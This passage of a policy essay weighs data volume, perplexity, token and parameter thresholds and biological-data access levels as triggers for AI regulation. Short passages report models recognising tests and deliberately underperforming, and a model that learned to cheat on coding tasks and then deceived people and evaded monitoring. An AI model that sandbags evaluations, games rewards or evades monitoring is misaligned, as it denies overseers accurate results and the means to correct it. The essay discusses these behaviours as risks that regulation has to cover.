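This problem arose with Claude Mythos Preview. Most benchmarks were too easy for it, so its combined score was less certain and could shift with the choice of benchmarks. With a combined index, researchers can at least add harder tests without changing the legal threshold, but someone has to keep writing those tests.

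A fixed threshold on such an index would also cover more and more models. Epoch AI found that the leading score rose by about 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared. At that rate, a threshold set at o3's level in April 2025 would be about 23 points below the leading model by December 2026. This growth in coverage is less of a problem than it is with a compute threshold, because regulators may still want to cover every model with o3's abilities if those abilities were dangerous in 2025.

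High scores on capability tests can partly reflect a test's similarity to the training data. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) found that models did better on many standard benchmarks when their training data used words in similar proportions to the test. Among training sets with similar overlap, larger ones still led to better results, so data volume had some predictive value of its own. Regulators can limit the effect of overlap by keeping some questions secret and including practical tasks.

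A model may also recognise a test and behave differently or deliberately underperform. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Testers can look for this by comparing a model with others trained on similar compute and data. If a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP does worse at hazardous biology than models trained with a tenth as much, its developer may have filtered the data, or the test may have failed to elicit the model's full ability. Records of compute and data therefore help testers decide which results to question.

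### Perplexity, between inputs and abilities

OpenAI's proposal for common limits uses a measure that falls between training inputs and tested abilities. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Developers would agree not to cross certain limits until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits about a week later, with safeguards required before each step up.

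*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A researcher gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate" as the next token. The researcher does the same for the other tokens, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. This average is the loss, also called the log-perplexity. The table shows two imaginary models.

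| Next token | Probability, model A | −ln | Probability, model B | −ln |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 5% | 3.00 | 8% | 2.53 |
| like | 40% | 0.92 | 50% | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 2% | 3.91 | 4% | 3.22 |
| Average (log-perplexity) | | 2.61 | | 2.15 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of this average, and lower values are better. It is about 13.6 for model A and 8.5 for model B. Model A's predictions are therefore as uncertain, on average, as a choice between 13.6 equally likely tokens.

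OpenAI measured 13 of its models on held-out text from its own codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to the same article. The three models typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 50%.

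The improvement has recently sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, estimates that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

Unlike a token count, perplexity reflects data quality. If a developer replaces 5 trillion tokens of spam with 5 trillion tokens of good writing, the count stays the same, but the model predicts new text better, so its perplexity falls. Perplexity also reflects model size. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, Chinchilla has a lower loss than the smaller Model C, which was trained on 26 times as many tokens.

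In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that models with the same pre-training loss did about equally well on other tasks, even if they differed in size and amount of training data. Some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a certain level. This makes loss a better single measure of pre-training than the number of tokens or parameters.

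*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who considers perplexity a better basis for pacing AI than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A developer that finds a more efficient method can improve its model without exceeding a compute limit, but the improvement will still lower the model's perplexity.

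However, the choice of test text matters. Removing virology papers from the training data would probably have little effect on how well a model predicts OpenAI's code. A regulator interested in biological risk could instead measure perplexity on biology papers, much as Rathi and Radford measured how well their filtered models predicted medical text. The regulator would still learn more about what the model knows than about its ability to carry out a project.

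### What a perplexity limit would miss

Perplexity measures the base model, before reinforcement learning. The table gives figures from Kaplan's reply for Anthropic, as reported in the Chinese commentary *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of a combined index.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
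| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Sonnet models improved from 130 to 140 between versions 3.5 and 3.7 with almost no change in loss.

A limit on perplexity could also change how developers train their models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a limit on pre-training would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. In Anthropic research from 2025, a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and evade monitoring in other situations.

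In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (95% range 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading closed models, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because developers under a limit would probably put more effort into post-training.

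Developers could also game the perplexity measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, AI Futures Project, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity on any text containing a Z would be infinite, because it gives the right token a probability of zero, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but a strange tokeniser or a different training objective might be harder to distinguish from an honest design choice. Auditors could read the code and the data, and briefly train the model to bring out hidden abilities.

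Differences between tokenisers also distort the figure, even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. Suppose a model's total loss on a 400-byte passage is 200. The average loss per token is 2.0 if the passage has 100 tokens and 3.3 if it has 60. Dividing by bytes gives 0.5 in both cases. Ivanov corrected for tokenisers in the open-model comparison, but Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not account for the company's switch to a new tokeniser with GPT-4o.

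Larsen and colleagues worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods during a limit without using them. Capabilities could then jump if the limit ended or someone stole the methods. They still support a perplexity limit as one part of a wider agreement, because a temporary slowdown would give people more time and companies could add rules for post-training later. They also think a third party could fairly easily build a shared data set for comparing companies.

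Pachocki also acknowledges that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. In the Chinchilla formula, this floor is the constant E. Without knowing the floor, regulators can't tell whether a drop from 0.70 to 0.68 is a small part of the remaining possible improvement or most of it.

These problems are less serious if regulators use perplexity only to decide when to test a model. Developers can measure it during training, and Kaplan notes that they can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. A regulator could require a full evaluation whenever a new base model reached a set perplexity. It would still need a separate rule for later training, because every model built on the same base has the same base perplexity.

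### Does testing in two stages work?

We can test the usual two-stage design with the earlier example, in which 10 of 200 models are dangerous and a threshold selects 40 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones. Suppose capability tests flag 90% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones.

| Approach | Models tested | Dangerous models found | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold alone, used as a verdict | 0 | 8 | 32 |
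| Threshold, then tests | 40 | About 7 | About 2 |
| Tests for every model | 200 | 9 | About 10 |

Compared with using the threshold alone, testing the models above it avoids flagging about 30 harmless models but misses roughly one more dangerous one. Testing every model finds two more dangerous models than this two-stage design but takes five times as many tests. The two-stage design is therefore a good compromise when tests are expensive, but improving the tests wouldn't help it find the two dangerous models that the threshold missed.

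Multiple-choice tests could fill part of that gap. They take little computing, so a law could require one for every general-purpose model, including those below the threshold, and call for expert evaluation if the score is high. Developers might deliberately lower their models' scores, so the regulator would need to repeat some of the tests itself.

Capability tests can't be the basis for every duty. Notification and protection against theft have to start before any test result is available, so a law has to tie them directly to a data or compute threshold. Heavier duties, such as restricting access or delaying release, can wait for the results.

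### Could a token count choose the models to test?

A threshold of 10 trillion tokens would probably miss few of the leading general-purpose models, and it would also cover the Qwen models distilled from R1 if the law counted the base model's data. Token counts rank models poorly by risk, but tests can correct the ranking of the models selected. A crude measure therefore does less harm when used to choose which models to test than when used to make the final judgment about their risk.

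The problem is the number of unnecessary tests. Of the seven models compared earlier, from Model C to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a threshold of 10 trillion tokens would select six, while a compute threshold of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would select only two. If an expert evaluation cost $200,000, testing the selected models would cost $1.2 million under the token threshold and $400,000 under the compute threshold.

Perplexity would rank base models more accurately than compute or token count, but a regulator can't calculate it without access to the model, and it isn't available until training is under way. Compute is available earlier, and it is easier to check and harder to game than token count.

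## What limited role could data measures play in oversight?

Regulators can set rules on the content of training data without setting a token threshold. They can require developers to remove hazardous text, and they can also restrict access to laboratory results that would help a model design viruses. Data volume is less useful, but it could still serve as evidence in decisions about individual models or as part of a rule that also uses model size, compute or content.

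### Acting on data without counting it

Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, make the broadest case for using data. Most legal work on training data concerns direct harms such as privacy breaches and copyright infringement. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that governments could also use data to monitor and limit what advanced models can do. They recommend five measures for different points in the supply chain:

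- People who produce data could plant canary tokens, unique strings that help reveal whether a developer trained a model on the data without permission.
- Developers could filter harmful content out of the data for pre-training and post-training.
- Developers and data vendors could report on their data sets, including the size.
- Companies could better protect their data sets, and the programs that generate data, against theft.
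- Vendors could check who their customers are, as banks do.

Gupta and colleagues add that many countries already have laws on classified material, personal information and images of child abuse. Governments could extend these laws to training data instead of writing new definitions of a dangerous model. Such rules also take effect before a developer uses any compute to train a model on the material.

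New data sets can also give regulators an early warning. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a post about a report from the US National Academies, calls biological data the leading indicator of emerging AI capabilities. Good biological data sets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, so a large new one in another area may show what models will soon be able to do.

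Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that data is hard to control. Thousands of developers can use copies of the same file, whereas a chip can be in only one data centre at a time. AI models can also generate substitutes for some restricted data. Customer checks can fail too, as the 24,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's distillation complaint suggest. Controls should therefore work best on data that is expensive to produce and not yet public, which excludes most web text.

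All of this supports acting on the content and supply of data, but it doesn't show that a model trained on more data is more dangerous, which is the assumption behind a token threshold.

### One factor in a decision about a single model

The EU can already consider data set size, among other criteria, when deciding whether to designate a particular model as a systemic risk. Officials who know a model's training compute and parameter count can estimate how many tokens it was trained on without asking the developer. A declared count is still useful, mainly when it disagrees with that estimate.

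Suppose a provider declares 12 trillion tokens of pre-training for a model whose compute and size imply 20 trillion. Unless one of the figures is wrong, about 40% of the compute went to something else, such as reinforcement learning or generating synthetic data. If the provider adds that only 4 trillion of the tokens were unique, officials also know that the model was trained on each of those three times on average.

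Officials would learn from this that much of the model's ability may come from late training, so they should test the finished version rather than judge it by its base model. A description of the data's content would probably be more informative. Gupta and colleagues suggest recording where each part of a data set came from and comparing the record with a ranked catalogue of risky information, which would give a first approximation of what the model could retrieve or work out.

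The main objection to this design is that a criterion with no fixed weight gives officials too much freedom and developers too little certainty. Gupta and colleagues make a similar complaint about legal definitions. Of the seven policy documents and proposals they compared, four mention large amounts of data without giving a threshold, which leaves companies room to argue that they are exempt.

The best reply is that no duty depends on the count alone. The Commission has to make an overall assessment, and a provider can ask it to reconsider. Recital 111, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, notes that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. An individual decision, unlike an automatic threshold, can take that later evidence into account. Treating a token count as one factor in such a decision is the safest way to use it,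 because an error in the count would rarely change the outcome.

### Enough tokens and enough parameters

A combined trigger would apply only to models that exceed both a data threshold and a parameter threshold. Gupta and colleagues argue that policymakers should consider the two together because extra parameters help only if a model has enough data to use them. Two of the definitions they compared already pair a large but unspecified amount of data with a minimum size, which they give as 1 billion parameters for the EU AI Act and 10 billion for the revoked US order.

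The table applies four rules to four models. The thresholds are 10 trillion tokens, 10 billion parameters and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of compute. The distilled model's token count includes its base model's data, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's parameter count includes only the parameters it uses for each token.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Tokens alone | Tokens and parameters | Tokens and compute | Compute alone |
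|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C (small and over-trained) | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Qwen 32B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 32 billion | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
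| Hypothetical large model | 400 billion | 5 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

Adding a minimum size fixes the most obvious fault of a token threshold, because Model C is no longer covered. It also exempts more small developers. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes at least 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which would cost about $240,000 at the 2026 price used earlier, compared with about $50,000 for Model C.

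The rule covers the distilled model only because the law counts the base model's data, but the rule doesn't distinguish that model from the ordinary Qwen model it was built on. The 7-billion-parameter version is too small to be covered, although it beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics.

A more basic problem is that adding a token condition to a compute threshold can only remove models from a rule's coverage. The hypothetical model took the most compute of the four, but every rule with a token condition misses it. A token condition also gives developers another way to avoid the rule, by training a larger model on slightly less text.

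A regulator could close this gap by covering any model that either exceeds both the token and parameter thresholds or took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. This rule would cover the last three models and leave out Model C. But a single compute threshold of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would sort these four models the same way and would give the regulator much less to define and check.

The two rules differ on some other models. The either-or rule covers DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but the simple compute threshold does not. That model uses 13 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 32 trillion tokens with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Only the compute threshold covers Falcon 180B, an older model that was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and did worse than the far smaller Llama 3 8B. In both cases the either-or rule gives the more sensible result, because it covers recent models trained intensively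 on a lot of text and excludes large ones trained on too little.

That is the best argument for a combined trigger, but two models are weak evidence. A regulator could also cover V4-Flash by lowering the compute threshold to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, though it would then have to evaluate more models like Falcon. Unless the regulator can run very few evaluations, this simpler rule seems better.

### A lower threshold for biological sequences

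The 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations in general, but a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". Heim and Koessler note that companies had to report planned activities as well as ongoing ones. By July 2024 no model had officially reached the general threshold, but researchers estimated that one had passed the biological one.

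That model was xTrimoPGLM-100B, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. Tsinghua University and BioMap Research trained the 100-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens of protein sequences, using about 6 × 10²³ operations. A general threshold of 10 trillion tokens would have missed it, since that is ten times the amount of data it was trained on. But both developers are in China, so a US reporting duty would probably not have applied to them anyway.

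More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the biological threshold. Compute for training such models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year, so the order would soon have covered many more of them. But the largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained used only about a seventeenth of the threshold compute, and it still learned enough about viruses for filtering to make a clear difference.

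The weak point was the word "primarily". Epoch AI gives the example of Galactica-120B, a language model trained with over 10²³ operations on text that included biological databases. The order's lower threshold probably didn't apply to it because most of its data was not biological. A general model trained with 10²⁵ operations could include all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences, and the lower threshold still wouldn't apply. If we assume those sequences average 200 amino acids, with one token per amino acid, they come to 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 14% of a 10-trillion-token training set.

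A developer could have escaped the lower threshold by adding data. If the developers of xTrimoPGLM-100B had mixed in slightly more than 1 trillion tokens of ordinary text, the model would no longer have been primarily biological. Its compute would have doubled to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, still far below the higher threshold of 10²⁶. The developers would have had no duty to report the model, even though it was trained on the same amount of protein data.

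A better rule would count only the compute spent on biological sequences, calculated as six times the number of parameters times the number of biological tokens. This would give 6 × 10²³ for xTrimoPGLM-100B, with or without the extra text, and about 1.4 × 10²⁴ for the general model. The order allowed for such a change, since its thresholds applied only until the Secretary of Commerce issued a formal definition.

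A token count is useful here because it measures exposure to one relevant kind of data, but the category is still very broad. In UniProtKB, a major protein database, 97% of the entries come from cellular organisms and only 2% from viruses, so most of the tokens counted under such a rule would have little to do with pandemics. The rule would also apply to each model separately, while scientists are combining biological models with general reasoning models and AI agents, according to *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026).

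### Levels of access to pathogen data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the broad category with five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which sort biological data by what a model could learn from it. The controls would restrict access to the data, so they would take effect before anyone trains a model.

| Level | Main content | Access |
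|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data, which is the vast majority | Unrestricted |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and structures from viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs of who used the data |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range and evasion of detection, for viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited users |
| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility and resistance to treatment, for viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
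| BDL-4 | Data on variants more transmissible, virulent or able to evade immunity than known natural ones, for viruses likely to cause human pandemics | Pre-screening |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure system in which they bring their code to the data and take away only results that have passed a check. If they trained a model there on highly hazardous data, they could not export its weights. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the detailed rules, which would apply to newly produced data from publicly funded and private laboratories.

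Data quantity plays a small part in this scheme. Bloomfield and colleagues want the Board to specify the virus families, the traits measured and the quantity of data that would place a data set at each level, but they don't suggest numbers. Data providers would also limit how much each user can download in a given period and investigate sudden increases.

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework, although Bloomfield and colleagues say they endorsed data controls in general. Separately, *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes a single tiered system for access to the US government's biological data, which would replace each agency's own agreements.

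Restricting the higher levels may not be enough. The framework assumes that a model needs measurements of what a virus does, because the effects of the virus's genes are hard to predict from the sequence alone. Yet Bloomfield and colleagues cite several models that predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and they accept that they would have to revise the framework if models can generalise well from large volumes of sequence data. In that case, data volume would matter more, and much of the necessary data would already be public. As Axios points out, nobody can withdraw data once it is on the open web.

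One argument for restricting access to new biological measurements is that they take money and expertise to produce, while computing power and programming skills are increasingly easy to get. Even if some dangerous abilities can be learned from public sequences, restricting new measurements could make others harder to reach. This argument is plausible, but Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels a set of hypotheses and ask for experiments that add or remove particular data sets and measure the effect.

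A further, practical objection is that the controls could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) discusses how the levels would have worked in the first days of that outbreak, when scientists needed to share data quickly. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This answers much of the concern, but somebody has to recognise the outbreak first, and even a week or two of delay could matter.

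The definitions also need work. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing US research rules as too vague for asking scientists what they can "reasonably anticipate", but their own levels use the same phrase. They leave the Board to turn the levels into objective rules. Lawfare's interview with Bloomfield and a colleague also covers the difficulty of classifying data by the capabilities it provides rather than the pathogen it describes.

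### Counting people instead of bytes

One US law outside AI uses quantities of data as a trigger. The Justice Department's bulk data rule restricts sales and other commercial transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba, or to people and companies tied to them. It took effect on 8 April 2025, according to CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*. The thresholds, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Bulk* (2025), are measured in people or devices over any 12-month period.

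| Type of data | Rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 people |
| Personal identifiers, such as linked names and passport numbers | 100,000 people |

Counting people works well here because the rule is meant to prevent blackmail, tracking and espionage, and each additional person in a data set is another potential target. The Department of Justice (2024) explained in an early notice that the data also has to be linked or linkable to identifiable individuals or groups.

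A single threshold in bytes would have produced absurd results. A human genome has about 3 billion letters, so 100 genomes stored at one byte per letter take up some 300 gigabytes, while a list of 100,000 nine-digit Social Security numbers takes up less than one megabyte. A threshold low enough to cover the list would also cover a small fraction of one person's genome.

Counting people also lets officials explain what a threshold means. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) rejects a proposal to raise the limit for identifiers to 1 million people, noting that a hostile government could then buy the passport and Social Security numbers of everyone in San Francisco from a single company. Nobody can explain in the same way what a model gains when its training data grows from 9 to 10 trillion tokens.

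Even so, the numbers are rough. The department set them by orders of magnitude, in proportion to the sensitivity of each type of data, because it found no evidence to support more precise figures. It asked for better evidence twice and followed up with individual commenters, but got nothing that would justify one figure over another. An AI regulator could also use broad steps where the evidence is weak.

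The rule also shows how a volume threshold can fail. If 50 American companies each gave the same buyer the genomes of 99 people, the buyer would have nearly 5,000 genomes, but no company would have reached the threshold of 100. The department used this example to argue against higher limits, but its existing limit also allows it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) had urged the department not to restrict the rule to bulk amounts. The final rule does have no threshold for some government-related data, including precise locations at listed military sites, where even one record may be harmful.

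Ordinary AI training has no unit equivalent to a person. A token has no fixed relation to harm, and its effect on a model depends on the rest of the training data and on the model's size. The closest equivalent is probably in biology, where a regulator could count the virus variants whose transmissibility or immune evasion a laboratory has measured. Each measurement is a separate fact about the hazard, and the count doesn't depend on a tokeniser or on how much harmless text surrounds it.

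A limit might then apply to any collection with more than, say, 1,000 measured variants from a listed virus family, and to collections of any size for the most dangerous ones. Like the bulk data rule, it would need a way to add up collections from different sources. To choose the figure, researchers could train models on increasing numbers of measurements, under secure conditions, and see when the models' predictions become good enough to cause concern.
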